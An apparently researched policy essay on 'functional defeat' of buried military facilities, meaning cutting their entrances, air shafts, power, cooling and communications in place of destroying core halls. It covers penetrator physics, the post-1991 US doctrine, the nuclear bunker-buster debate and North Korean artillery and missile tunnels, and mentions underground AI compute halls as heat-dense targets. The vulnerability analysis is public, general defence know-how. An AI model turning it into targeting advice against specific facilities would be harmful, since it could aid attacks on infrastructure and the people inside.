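# Functional defeat of buried facilities: striking entrances, shafts and utilities, and what it means for underground AI compute

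## What a buried facility needs from the surface

Functional defeat means stopping an underground facility from doing its job for some period without destroying the rooms at its core. The attacker strikes the tunnel entrances, air shafts, power lines, water supplies and communications that connect those rooms to the surface. Structural defeat, the older aim, means destroying the rooms and their contents. American planners began to prefer functional defeat in the 1990s, as more governments put their most valuable weapons and command posts under more rock than a conventional bomb can get through. The case for functional defeat is that bombs do little against rock, while a facility needs a lot from outside to work.

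### From covered trenches to mountain tunnels

The US military calls any facility built to withstand attack a "hard and deeply buried target", even if it is not buried deeply, or at all. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) classifies a buried facility as shallow if the roof of its working space is less than 20 metres down, and deep if it is 20 metres down or more. Engineers call the soil or rock above the roof the overburden. This report calls the working space the core hall.

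Most shallow facilities are "cut-and-cover", meaning builders dig a hole, build a concrete box in it and cover the box with earth. In *Deeply Buried Facilities*, a paper for the US Air War College, Sepp (2000) put the great majority of underground facilities in this class and was certain that conventional bombs could defeat them. Deep facilities are usually tunnels blasted or bored into a hillside. An observer in the air can see an entrance and a heap of broken rock, but has to guess at the rest.

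By the time of the 2005 study, the Defense Intelligence Agency had counted about 10,000 hard and deeply buried targets in the territory of potential US adversaries. Roughly a fifth had a major strategic function, such as commanding forces or making and storing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and more than half of those were in or near cities. Many of the command complexes and missile tunnels were 100 to 400 metres deep, most of them less than 250. A few were 500 or even 700 metres deep, in sound granite or limestone. The count of strategic sites was rising by about 10 percent a year, mostly because US intelligence was discovering older sites.

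The study also describes representative sites. One is a tunnel for short-range missiles, under 120 metres of soil and limestone, with two entrances. Another is a reserve command post for nuclear forces, under 400 to 700 metres of sandstone, with two tunnel entrances and one vertical shaft. The extra rock over the command post protects its core hall but not its entrances or shaft.

### Why bombs stop short

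A penetrator is a bomb built to pass through soil, rock or concrete before it explodes. It has a narrow, heavy steel case and no engine to drive it once it is in the ground, so it goes only as far as the speed it arrives with will carry it. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, has been firing and dropping such objects into the ground since 1960, and C. W. Young fitted an equation to the results. In simplified form:

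depth ∝ S × N × (m/A)^0.7 × V

Here S measures how easily the ground gives way, N describes the shape of the nose, m/A is the bomb's mass divided by its cross-sectional area, and V is its speed on impact. Depth depends most on the ground. The National Research Council used an S of 0.76 for medium-strength rock and 8 for silty clay, so the same bomb goes about ten times as deep in clay. For three designs of nuclear penetrator, the greatest depths it considered credible were 4 to 8 metres in medium rock, 11 to 19 in weak rock and 79 to 115 in clay.

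The same arithmetic applies to conventional bombs. Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025) reports that an NPR science correspondent used an equation from the study to estimate how deep the GBU-57, the 30,000-pound bomb that the United States dropped on Iran in 2025, would go. The result was 80 metres in silty clay and 7.9 metres in medium-strength rock. Press graphics at the time had shown the bomb reaching about 60 metres. The equation gives an average for varied ground, and test penetrators have gone as much as 50 percent deeper in rock than predicted, but even that would take the bomb to only about 12 metres. Cracks and changes of layer in real rock can also hinder the bomb by turning it off its path.

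The explosion sends a shock wave deeper into the rock than the bomb itself reaches, but the wave weakens quickly as it spreads. A hall under 100 metres of granite still has a great deal of rock between it and the explosion.

A penetrator goes deeper if it arrives faster, but the load it can survive limits its speed. An object that arrives at speed V and stops within a distance D undergoes an average deceleration of V²/2D. In Young's equation, D grows roughly in proportion to V, so the deceleration does too. Doubling the speed therefore roughly doubles both the depth and the load on the case, fuze and explosive. Two of the calculated designs show the trade-off. A 184-kilogram penetrator arriving at 1,000 metres a second reaches 7.2 metres into medium rock, with a peak deceleration of 10,000 g, the most the tested warheads could take. A 2,668-kilogram bomb arriving at half that speed reaches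 7.5 metres with a quarter of the peak load.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons* (2005) estimates that a penetrating bomb breaks up above about one kilometre a second and can reach a depth of at most 10 to 20 feet (3 to 6 metres) in concrete. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Threats Go Deep* (1997), the civilian deputy director of the Pentagon's Defense Special Weapons Agency told reporters that above the speed limit, a faster bomb penetrates less deeply than a slower one because the penetrator wears away as it goes. Doubling the bomb's mass per square centimetre of cross-section adds only about 60 percent to the depth, and the bomb can't be heavier than the aircraft can lift.

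Raymond Jeanloz, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the 2005 study, told NPR that digging deeper costs less than penetrating to the new depth. According to Sepp, the machines that bored the Channel Tunnel advanced about 50 metres a day at their best, six times the depth the GBU-57 can penetrate in medium rock by NPR's calculation.

The National Research Council concluded that only nuclear weapons can destroy targets deep underground, and even their reach is limited. A 300-kiloton weapon exploding 3 metres down in granite would have about an even chance of collapsing a tunnel 350 to 400 metres below. For 95 percent confidence, the tunnel could be no deeper than about 250 metres. Fallout would be unavoidable because no penetrator goes deep enough to contain the blast. In a 2001 report to Congress, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon had already said that its existing and planned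 forces could not threaten all buried targets with destruction and were least able to threaten the deep ones.

### The surface connections

Sepp observed that underground facilities normally use the same power, water, sewage and telephone networks as everyone else. Some can "button up" by closing their doors and living on internal supplies, but only for a limited time. American soldiers call the connections to the surface umbilicals. The Department of the Army's *Subterranean Operations* (2019), its manual for fighting underground, groups them under power, communications, life support and transport. The table below divides them into slightly finer categories and adds some general engineering.

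| Surface connection | What it does | What happens inside without it | What delays the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portals (tunnel mouths) and access tunnels | Let people, vehicles, materials and products in and out | Shifts cannot change, stocks run down, and nothing inside can leave | Stores of food, fuel and parts; other entrances |
| Ventilation shafts | Bring in fresh air; carry off stale air, fumes and exhaust | Oxygen falls, carbon dioxide and fumes build up, and people must stop work or leave | The air already in the tunnels; carbon dioxide scrubbers; fewer people |
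| Power lines | Run machines, computers, lights, fans and pumps | Work stops, and so do air handling and drainage | Batteries; generators and their fuel |
| Water and sewage pipes | Supply drinking water and often cooling water; remove waste | Water-fed cooling fails and hygiene worsens | Tanks; a well inside the facility |
| Cooling equipment at the surface | Moves waste heat to outside air or water (heat rejection) | The halls warm up until people or machines must stop | Cold rock; stored chilled water; a lighter workload |
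| Cables and antennas | Carry orders, data and warnings | The facility may run normally but cannot command anyone or deliver its data | Spare cables, buried antennas, couriers |

People are affected early when the air goes bad. Normal air is 21 percent oxygen. According to the Army manual, people pant at 17 percent, become dizzy and get headaches at 15, and fall unconscious and possibly die below 9. Carbon dioxide from their breathing makes it harder to concentrate even at levels under 1 percent. These effects take time to develop because a large tunnel complex holds a great deal of air. Sepp, who was looking for ways to drive people out, conceded that a facility without its environmental controls might get stuffy, but that the surrounding rock would hold temperature and humidity nearly steady for the first 24 hours. That is reassuring for a storage site or a lightly staffed command post,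 but it would not apply to a hall full of machines that turn a large supply of electricity into heat, of which AI computers are an extreme case.

The connections in the table also depend on one another. A diesel generator can replace a lost power line, but it burns fuel, which has to come in through a portal once the tanks are empty. It also takes in air and gives off carbon monoxide, which has to go out through a shaft, and the fans that move the air need power. A facility can therefore have a backup for every connection and still stop when it loses two at once. Designers know this, and the National Research Council found that the harder sites typically have redundant ventilation, power and communications.

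### Stores, launch bases and working plants

How much any of this matters depends on what the facility is for. The Army manual lists five functions: command and control, operations, production, storage and protection. For functional defeat, a broader grouping based on what must cross the surface for the facility to function is more useful.

An underground store needs almost nothing from the surface. Shells, missiles or drums of nuclear material can sit behind a blocked door for months, and some will still be in perfect condition when the owner digs them out. Blocking the door only delays the owner, though a delay may be all the attacker wants. For chemical or biological weapons, the Union of Concerned Scientists thought sealing the exits was the most sensible option, provided someone kept them sealed until troops could take the site.

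A missile launcher or gun at an underground launch base is protected in its tunnel but has to come out to fire. The Defense Special Weapons Agency's deputy director made this point about Scud tunnels in 1997 remarks to reporters, published by the Air & Space Forces Association, and said that the attacker therefore tries to block the way in and out. The value of blocking a portal depends on timing. A three-day closure at the start of a war may keep a launcher out of the only fighting that matters, but in peacetime it would do its owner little harm.

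A working plant needs continuous supply. A factory, a laboratory or an enrichment plant such as Iran's at Fordow takes in power, air and materials for as long as it runs, and gives out heat, waste and a product. A hall of AI computers would also belong in this class. Command posts fit best here too, although they consume far less, because a headquarters that can't get its messages out has stopped working. Plants can be the hardest of the three to shut because their builders install backups, but they are also the only kind that a long enough interruption of power or air will reliably stop. A stopped plant keeps whatever it has already made, so an enrichment plant that shuts down temporarily becomes a store.

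Real sites combine these types. The missile tunnel in the 2005 study had a maintenance area where crews fitted chemical warheads to the missiles. The tunnel served as a store until the day of use, then as a launch base.

### Counting in days

Structural defeat can be judged by whether the hall collapsed, but functional defeat has to be measured by how long the facility is out of action. In 1997 the director of the Defense Special Weapons Agency, who still called it "functional kill", described the aim as putting a facility out of action for a specified period, "but not forever". The Army calls a facility "functionally mitigated" once its critical umbilicals no longer work, but a facility that meets this definition on the day of the strike may not meet it a month later.

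Repair speed therefore matters as much as damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its power line and has generator fuel for ten days. If crews restore the line within a week, the plant never stops. If repairs take forty days, it stands idle for thirty. Halving the repair time to twenty days would cut the outage by two-thirds, to ten days. Safely stored spare transformers and digging machines can help the defender more than another fifty metres of rock.

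The attacker can respond with a restrike, a further attack on the same point after the repair, but this means continuing to watch and bomb the site instead of raiding it once. Restrikes also depend on battle damage assessment, the estimate after a strike of what was damaged and for how long, which is difficult here because rock hides the interior. A satellite can show rubble across a portal, but not how much fuel is left in the tanks or whether the owner has another way in. The agency's director called intelligence the biggest problem with tunnels even before a strike, because nobody outside can see where they run. Sepp had the same worry about sealing a site, since the attacker can rarely be sure of having found every opening, and some of the vents on the hillside may be decoys with heaters to imitate warm exhaust.

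## How functional kill became the aim, 1991 to 2009

Air forces were closing tunnels long before the Pentagon had a term for it. On the night of 8 June 1944, two days after the Normandy landings, a Royal Air Force squadron attacked a railway tunnel at Saumur in western France to hold back German reinforcements. The squadron's account (IBCC Digital Archive, *Railway tunnel and bridge, Saumur, operation narrative*) records the first use of the Tallboy, a new 12,000-pound penetrating bomb. According to *After the Dams Raid* (Owen, 2013), one Tallboy exploded inside the tunnel and others cut the tracks outside. German crews had reopened one track as far as the tunnel mouth by 23 June, but they could not repair the roof without first pulling down the damaged part, and falling spoil kept blocking the lines below. Bomber Command (1944), which followed the repairs from the air, reported that trains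 still could not get through on 10 August. That summer British bombers also dropped Tallboys on Wizernes in northern France, where the Germans were building a V-2 launch base under a huge concrete dome. The dome survived, but the hillside around it gave way, and the builders abandoned the site unfinished.

### After the Gulf War

The modern idea of functional kill grew out of the 1991 Gulf War. According to figures Sepp took from the Pentagon's official history, the American-led coalition flew about 1,900 sorties against Iraqi leadership sites, command and communications centres, and suspected nuclear, chemical and biological plants. Most of these targets were above ground or in shallow bunkers, and precision bombs worked well against them. In 1997 remarks published by the Air & Space Forces Association, Major General Gary Curtin, director of the Defense Special Weapons Agency, said the owners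 of such bunkers no longer thought them hard enough and were building into mountains instead. Sepp described governments converting caves and disused mines or digging new tunnels, and cited a suspected chemical weapons plant at Tarhunah in Libya.

This account, which American officials repeated for years, is probably only half right. Curtin himself said that the Koreans had been building into mountains for a long time, and the later rise in the count of strategic sites came mostly from US intelligence finding old ones. The war did not start the digging, though it may have sped it up. It certainly made Washington pay more attention to tunnels, because American aircraft could now destroy almost any building they could find but could not destroy tunnels.

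The war also gave planners a reason to be careful about blowing up bunkers. Shortly after the fighting ended, US Army troops destroyed an Iraqi bunker at Khamisiyah that held chemical weapons. Sepp noted that nine years later, researchers were still studying whether this had made American veterans ill. An attacker who shuts down a facility without breaking it open runs less risk of releasing its contents.

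### The 1997 briefing

Curtin and his civilian deputy, George Ullrich, met the reporters in Washington on 16 July 1997. Their agency had until recently been the Defense Nuclear Agency, and Ullrich said its old measure of success was structural damage over a large area. He said conventional weapons could not meet that standard against a tunnel. Engineers had tried shaped charges, two-stage weapons and rocket-boosted penetrators, but each added only a little depth. Some tunnels were deep enough to challenge even nuclear weapons, which Curtin thought were unacceptable in most cases.

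So they proposed changing the standard. Curtin wanted planners to give up on "smashing a facility" and look for the system whose loss would shut it down. His examples were power, communications, ventilation, the entrances and, for a missile base, the launch pad outside. Ullrich thought every tunnel facility probably had such "Achilles' heels." He said a site built to seal itself off would be harder to shut down, but even that site could not stay isolated over the long term.

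The argument is reasonable, but "over the long term" is vague. A command post with a month of fuel and food may outlast the war. Ullrich did not say how long he had in mind, and in 1997 he could hardly have known. The agency was still testing the effects of high explosives on tunnels at the Nevada nuclear test site, and Curtin said he had no conclusion, only "some progress". The new Air Force penetrator that he praised at the same briefing was mainly for shallow bunkers of reinforced concrete.

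Both men said the approach depended on intelligence about what lay behind the entrance. Curtin said an attacker without the blueprints has to work out the layout some other way, and his agency was developing sensors with Sandia that could be placed on the ground around a site to detect vibrations and electrical emissions.

Functional kill requires more of this knowledge than the nuclear plans it was meant to replace. A planner who wants to crush a hall with a large enough nuclear weapon has to know roughly where it is, but shutting it down requires knowing what it runs on, where those supplies come from and what will take over when they fail. A planner who is wrong about the fuel store or the number of air shafts can hit every target on the list and still leave the facility running.

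### Sepp on sealing a mountain

Sepp took up the problem in 2000. He was an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had been a UN weapons inspector in Iraq and later worked on requirements for the B-2 bomber. He deliberately excluded air-dropped bombs from his study and looked for alternatives, mostly soldiers on the ground with explosives and some equipment that did not yet exist.

His simplest proposal was to entomb the facility by collapsing every way in and out: the main tunnels, the ventilation and lift shafts, and the emergency exits. He thought this might be quicker where attackers could not easily get near the core hall. He also imagined a faster-expanding version of the insulating foam sold in hardware shops, to plug the holes and keep anything toxic inside.

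He also wanted to attack the power supply at the power station, in the grid or at the cables leading in, but he assumed that any serious facility would have its own generators. He hoped for high-power microwave weapons, then in development, which would damage electronics by sending a surge of energy down a facility's cables and antennas. Such a weapon might knock out the generators' controls along with the computers. It would need the antennas in place to carry the surge, so a commander who had already disabled them could not use them this way.

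Sepp gave as much space to what a facility's designer can do. One design rule he reported came from a 1961 study for a deep American command post. If the entry tunnel is 500 times as long as it is wide, the blast from an explosion at its mouth should die away before it reaches the core hall. A tunnel 16 feet across, wide enough for ordinary construction machines, would have to be 8,000 feet long, or about 2.4 kilometres. Blast doors stop the blast for less money, but the long tunnel also hides the hall. An attacker who has found the entrance knows only that the hall lies within 8,000 feet of it, an area of about 19 square kilometres.

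Hiding the hall matters less against a functional attack, which isn't meant to reach it, but the air shafts can be hard to find because they can surface anywhere over the same area. Designers can disguise them with vegetation, cool the exhaust by mixing in outside air, and put up dummy entrances and antennas as well as the heated dummy vents. Sepp expected them to duplicate the communications links too, because those were an obvious weak point. He also noted that miners commonly drill rough escape shafts to the surface. The builders of a military site, he said, could stop theirs just short of it, leaving a thin cover for the people inside to break through. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2004), an unsigned commentary in favour of functional defeat, relayed reports that North Korea had done this.

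Sepp thought entombment was realistic mainly for smaller facilities, because an attacker can rarely be sure of having found every opening. The chance of finding them all falls as a facility gets larger and has more openings. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of finding each opening (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of finding all of them would be 0.9^6, or about 53 percent, for six openings and 28 percent for twelve. One missed shaft may be enough to supply air and let people come and go, and a repair crew can start from there.

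A missed escape shaft might keep a command post operating but would be no use to a missile launcher, so sealing the entrances is more likely to work against a launch base than against a headquarters, even when the intelligence on both is equally poor.

Sepp expected other governments to respond by digging deeper, building harder structures and making some facilities mobile. He counted this as a success for the United States because it would cost those governments a great deal. That is hard to reconcile with Jeanloz's point that digging deeper costs less than building a weapon that can reach the new depth. If Jeanloz is right, the attacker has to spend more than the defender to keep up.

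### The nuclear alternative

Some still thought destruction was possible. According to Sepp, the Clinton administration had overturned a plan to use nuclear weapons from B-2 bombers against deep targets. The Defense and Energy departments still ran a classified study in 1997, Project Sand Dune, on nuclear solutions for the hardest of them. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Keeps Options Open on Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons* (2002) notes that a report the two departments sent to Congress in October 2001 mentioned the project. Two campaign groups made the report public that December, while American aircraft were bombing caves in Afghanistan.

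The departments told Congress that they had no programme to build a new nuclear weapon for buried targets but were looking into options and costs. Bleek pointed out in *Report Says U.S. Studying New Nuclear Capabilities* that they offered a second possible justification for such a weapon, besides the deep sites that existing forces could not reach: only nuclear weapons could destroy chemical and biological agents along with their containers. The United States already had one nuclear penetrator, the B61-11 bomb, but it reached only a shallow depth in rock. Critics such as Nuclear Watch New Mexico, in *The Cutting Edge of Future U.S. Nuclear Weapons?*, saw the departments' report as a sign that the government meant to develop smaller nuclear weapons, which they considered more dangerous because a president would be readier to use them.

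The Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator study followed in May 2003. It examined whether an existing bomb, either the B61 or the B83, could survive being driven into rock inside a heavier case. Neither was a small weapon. A nuclear explosion a few metres underground puts far more energy into the ground than one on the surface, which loses much of its energy to the air. Three metres of penetration gives most of this benefit. The National Research Council estimated in 2005 that a shallow burst could do the same damage to a buried target with 15 to 25 times less explosive power, which would make a 300-kiloton penetrator equivalent to a surface burst of 4.5 to 7.5 megatons.

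Supporters argued that enemy leaders would be easier to deter if they had nowhere to hide. They also argued that a president might never use the big Cold War weapons because they would kill too many civilians, so a smaller weapon with the same effect underground would be a more credible threat. Opponents answered that the weapon would make nuclear use more likely and encourage other countries to get nuclear weapons. They added that a government facing it could dig deeper or move its leaders and weapons elsewhere.

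Functional defeat entered the debate over nuclear earth penetrators as the non-nuclear option. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Earth Penetrator Weapons*, a background paper for members of Congress, describes attacks on power supplies, ventilation and exits by special forces or guided bombs as a possible way to defeat deep structures. The Federation of American Scientists argued that nuclear weapons are essential only if one assumes that the target has to be destroyed. Jonathan Medalia, who tried to clarify the debate in the Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* in January 2005, left open whether the attacker must destroy the target or only disable it, and for how long. The disagreement depends on what the attacker needs to achieve. Keeping an enemy's missiles underground for a week doesn't require a nuclear penetrator, but blocking the entrance does little for an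 attacker who needs to eliminate a stock of anthrax permanently.

Destroying stored anthrax was the better argument for the nuclear weapon, but it was still weak. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the shock wave travels far into rock and may crush a tunnel, but the bomb and its fireball do not, so the heat meant to neutralise the agents stays near the surface. The National Research Council likewise concluded that the weapon would have to explode inside the storage chamber to destroy the agents. In an attack on a chemical weapons plant, the explosion would probably kill many more civilians than the released chemicals would.

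The Council's casualty estimates were worse for the programme. *NAS Committee Reviews “Bunker Buster” Weapons* (2005), a summary from the American Institute of Physics, gives a range of thousands to more than a million casualties for an attack in or near a crowded city, and hundreds to hundreds of thousands in remote country, depending on the size of the weapon and the wind. A buried weapon would cause two to ten times fewer city casualties than a surface burst with 25 times the power. But more than half of the strategic sites were in or near cities, so even the reduced casualties could be very high.

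By then Congress had already refused funding once. *Bunker Busters*, a February 2006 Congressional Research Service paper in the same series as Medalia's earlier one, sets out the budget history in a table. It lists a combined 2006 request of $4.0 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of US warheads, and $4.5 million for the Pentagon.

| Budget year | Administration's plan or request ($ million) | What Congress provided ($ million) |
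|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 2004 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| 2005 | 27.6 | 0 |
| 2006 | 8.5 | 0, but 4.0 for a study of a conventional penetrator |
| 2007 | 0 | The agency had closed the project |

In 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had insisted that the project was a study, "nothing more and nothing less". The 2005 budget request hurt the project by making that assurance much harder to believe. It showed a five-year total of $484.7 million, most of it for developing the weapon if the study went well. Linton Brooks, who headed the nuclear agency, explained that the law required five-year projections and that the later sums were placeholders. Representative Ellen Tauscher told him that they showed a clear intent to develop the weapon before anyone knew whether it would work. Congress had already required the agency to get specific permission before beginning engineering development,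 so the placeholders were not a commitment.

Both chambers had voted down attempts to strip the study's funding from the 2005 defence authorisation bill, yet the final appropriations act contained none. The National Research Council published its casualty figures months later, in April 2005, so they cannot explain that refusal, though they gave opponents better evidence when the funding came up again. Rumsfeld was still defending the study the week the figures came out, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. The Senate voted to keep $4.0 million for it, but on 25 October 2005 Senator Pete Domenici announced that the nuclear agency had dropped its request and would concentrate on conventional penetrators.

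After Congress turned down the nuclear weapon, the replacement money went into making a conventional bomb penetrate deeper, not into functional defeat. Ullrich had warned that deeper penetration would bring only small gains.

### Afghan caves and a granite mountain

The Defense Special Weapons Agency had meanwhile become part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which the Pentagon set up in 1998. To address the problems Curtin had described, the new agency began in 2002 to pair its engineers, who knew what explosives do to tunnels, with Defense Intelligence Agency specialists in underground facilities, who were trying to find out what the tunnels contained. It also worked on thermobaric weapons, which produce more prolonged heat and pressure than ordinary explosives. According to the 2005 National Academies study, a demonstration programme for one such weapon was meant to functionally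 defeat tunnels, especially those sheltering leaders and command posts. Functional defeat now covered weapons that work inside a tunnel as well as attacks on its supplies.

The agency was able to check its work on real caves in August 2007, when it sent a team to examine several sites at Tora Bora at the request of the US air commanders for the region. American aircraft had bombed al-Qaeda's hideouts in this mountain area of Afghanistan in 2001. James Tegnelia, the agency's director, wrote in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 12 March 2008 that recent field assessments had shown less progress against buried targets than the agency had believed (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Technologies to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2008). "The defense is prevailing," he told the senators, and American weapons were at risk of falling further behind.

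Tegnelia did not say in public what the team had found in the caves. He described the visit to Tora Bora in one part of his testimony and gave the gloomy verdict in another. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Facing the Hard Truth* connected the two, which is a reasonable reading because he mentioned no other field assessment in the testimony. His remedies were more powerful explosives, better computer models and the 30,000-pound penetrator, then in development.

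The verdict counts against bombs and the models that predict their effects underground. It is weak evidence about whether cutting a facility's supplies works, because a cave that shelters fighters has hardly any supplies to cut. It has no ventilation plant or power line, and men with shovels can clear its entrance. But any functional attack would also need predictions. If the agency had misjudged what its bombs would do to a cave, it had reason to doubt its estimates of how long a bombed tunnel entrance would stay shut.

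A few years later the Air Force Research Laboratory was still looking for a method. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the laboratory had asked industry for non-nuclear ideas that could be ready within 20 years, and had tentatively planned a demonstration for about 2031, so the request probably dates from around 2011. The laboratory wanted ways to "functionally defeat" a test case, a well-defended command and communications centre in a tunnel complex at the foot of a granite mountain, with two portals and 60 metres of granite over both.

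The rock above the entrances was several times thicker than any conventional bomb could penetrate, and an attacker would also have to fight past the defences. This made the case a hard one, because functional defeat usually assumes that the entrances are exposed even when the core hall is out of reach. A designer who had read Sepp might have planned much the same facility. About fourteen years after Curtin told reporters to stop thinking about smashing things, the Air Force had adopted his aim as official language and was allowing itself another two decades to find a way to achieve it.

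### Untested in war

Judging by what they had published by 2009, American planners considered it settled that conventional bombs would not reach a hall deep inside a mountain, and they knew Congress would not fund a nuclear weapon that might. They expected the openings and supplies to be the weak points, if intelligence could find them all.

There was no public record of anyone attempting a functional kill in war against the kind of target that worried planners most, a deep, working plant with its own generators, several air shafts and repair crews standing by. The bunkers of 1991 were shallow, and the Afghan caves had almost nothing to cut off. Saumur came closest to a measured result. A single raid there closed a railway tunnel for two months, but anyone could find the tunnel's two ends on a map, and German engineers had to repair it during an invasion. Nobody could confidently say how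 many days of work a plant would lose to a wrecked air shaft or a lost power line, or how often bombers would have to return.

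## North Korea: closing artillery caves, missile tunnels and a nuclear test site

North Korea gave American planners their most urgent reason to learn how long a blocked tunnel stays shut. Seoul's northern districts are only about 30 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean guns and rockets. Since the 1960s the North has put many of those weapons underground, along with its missiles, command posts and arms factories. Nobody has attacked these sites in war, so the public evidence about closing them comes from models of an artillery battle and from North Korea's nuclear test site, where the North blew up the tunnel entrances in 2018 and dug its way back into one tunnel in 2022.

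### What lies underground

North Korea began digging in response to the Korean War, when American and allied aircraft devastated every major North Korean city. In December 1962 its founder, Kim Il Sung, announced a policy of fortifying the entire country, and the next year he told his people, "We must dig into the ground to protect ourselves." The Defense Intelligence Agency's *North Korea Military Power*, which covers events up to September 2021, calls the result the largest and most fortified underground programme in the world. According to the agency, the facilities shelter leaders, missiles, weapons of mass destruction, war supplies and parts of the arms industry. A road network under Pyongyang would hide Kim Jong Un and other senior leaders in a crisis.

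The agency's public estimate is "thousands" of underground facilities and bunkers, with no narrower range. Any total depends on what one counts. Heilig (2000), in *Subterranean Warfare*, a US Army major's paper for the Air Command and Staff College, put the artillery and heavy mortar positions alone at several thousand. Anderson and Press (2025), in *Lost Seoul?*, counted sites instead of positions and estimated that there are 170 to 200 within 60 kilometres of the capital, of which they found 171 on Google Earth. At six guns per site, these could hold more than 1,000 guns, several times the number they expect the North to have available for shelling Seoul.

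Guns near the border are easier to count than tunnels, because each artillery site has firing positions and a barracks in the open. The Defense Intelligence Agency thinks North Korea may have dug more than twenty tunnels under the border to slip soldiers into the South, but it lists only four discoveries, all between 1974 and 1990.

The Korea Daily's *North Korea Expands Underground Missile Sites Placed Close to China* describes two missile bases at the other end of the country, less than 30 kilometres from the Chinese border. Hoejung-ni, begun around 2003 and in operation since 2021, has two underground storage facilities. Yongjo-ri has twelve tunnels, half of them for missiles. An attack there might do damage in China and bring the Chinese army into the war, so the location protects the tunnel entrances, which the rock and soil above the tunnels cannot do.

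### Guns that have to come outside

North Korea has more than 21,000 artillery pieces, but only two types can reach Seoul: the Koksan, a large self-propelled gun, and a truck that launches 240-millimetre rockets. Anderson and Press, political scientists at George Washington University and Dartmouth, estimate that 162 of each would be available. They assume that all the Koksans and half the rocket trucks would fight from the fortified sites.

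About two-thirds of those sites have only sheds for the guns. The rest have shelters cut into a hillside, with a metal door, a concrete roof and a layer of earth on top. The crews probably can't fire from inside. A Koksan gun is 15 metres long, and for full range its crew has to raise the 10-metre barrel to 45 degrees. In a closed space, the gun's noise and blast could disable the crew, as could a rocket launcher's exhaust. So the gun has to roll out to fire. It fires about two rounds in five minutes and then needs up to ten minutes to pack up.

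This is why planners aimed at entrances, as Pentagon officials had proposed for Scud tunnels in 1997. A rocket can stop a gun from firing without hitting it, by jamming the door or bringing the hillside down in front of it. If the crew needs a day to dig itself out, the gun can't fire during the hours when Seoul's streets and offices are full of people.

Anderson and Press also model an even purer case of functional defeat, in which South Korean howitzers scatter mines around the sites. The mines leave the guns, shelters and doors intact but make it dangerous to drive out. Anderson and Press assume the mines stop the guns at a quarter of the mined targets.

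North Korea's builders put gun positions on reverse slopes, the sides of hills that face away from the enemy, and protected some with reinforced concrete walls. The doors of the buried shelters near Seoul face north. A shell from the south must clear the ridge and fall steeply to hit one, and an earth bank in front of the door stops fragments and shells fired on a flat path. Heilig thought in 2000 that it would be virtually impossible for American artillery to locate and destroy these positions. Since then, the allies have acquired satellite-guided rockets with penetrating warheads, and anyone can look for the sites on a computer.

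A shelter or tunnel with a second exit is harder to close. Satellite images of the Sangnam-ni missile base from November 2000, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, show a hardened drive-through shelter and two possible tunnel entrances. A launcher in a drive-through shelter can leave by either end, so an attacker has to block both. Heilig also reported that tunnels might connect some of the artillery positions.

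The North can also move its weapons out before the attack. The rocket trucks can pack up in about two minutes, and Anderson and Press expect half of them to spend the war moving around the countryside. The Defense Intelligence Agency says the missile force has more than 200 mobile launchers, whose crews practise leaving their garrisons and hiding. Blocking the portals of a missile base works only while the launchers are inside, and a crisis gives their commanders a reason to send them out early. But dispersal uses scarce fuel, wears out old vehicles and depends on junior officers making their own decisions, which North Korean training discourages.

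Buried command posts are a different problem because only messages have to come out of them. In a 2019 interview with Marine Corps Times, US Air Force Brigadier General Craig Baker recommended functional defeat for underground sites. He said analysts could learn a good deal by watching for weeks or months to see who and what goes in, but that the layout inside the mountain "is really a best guess".

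### How fast the guns could fall silent

Published estimates of what North Korean shelling would do to Seoul differ widely, partly because they make very different assumptions about how fast the allies could suppress the artillery. The Nautilus Institute's *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*, a 2012 study by Roger Cavazos, estimated about 30,000 casualties, a figure that Anderson and Press treat as deaths. They report that Cavazos assumed the allies would destroy only 1 percent of the artillery an hour. A 2020 RAND Corporation study allowed for allied fire but did not publish its method.

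| Estimate | How quickly the allies stop the artillery | Deaths in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Cavazos, 2012 | 1 percent destroyed per hour | About 30,000 |
| RAND, 2020 | Some allowance for allied fire | 6,620 to 10,680 in the first hour |
| Anderson and Press: war starts during a crisis | Allies fire back after 10 minutes; guns at fortified sites stop almost at once | About 2,600 |
| The same, but half the buried shelters resist rockets | Surviving shelters last 8 hours | About 2,900 |
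| Anderson and Press: allies strike first | Cruise missiles hit the sites before the shelling | About 700 |

How quickly the allies silence the artillery in the Anderson and Press model depends on assumptions, some of which favour the attacker and some the defender. The allies fire two guided rockets at each shelter, and each rocket has a 67 percent chance of disabling it, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.33², or 89 percent. On average, about 27 of the 243 guns and launchers at the fortified sites would still be able to fire. These also fall silent in the model because Anderson and Press assume that North Korean units stop fighting after losing three-quarters of their strength. If the remaining crews stayed at their guns, the firing would last longer.

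The model also assumes that the allies know fairly well which sites are in use. The 243 weapons would fill only about 41 of up to 200 sites, and the allies attack 57. Firing two rockets at every shelter at all 200 sites would take 2,400 rockets. The allies' available launchers carry 1,296 before reloading, enough to hit each shelter once. Empty shelters could therefore help the North if the allies could not tell they were empty.

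Anderson and Press tested one weakness in their own analysis by assuming that half the buried shelters were too strong for rockets. The guns in them would keep firing until aircraft or heavier missiles arrived, perhaps eight hours later. This assumption added only about 300 deaths to their estimate, because most people who seek shelter in Seoul would have found it within half an hour.

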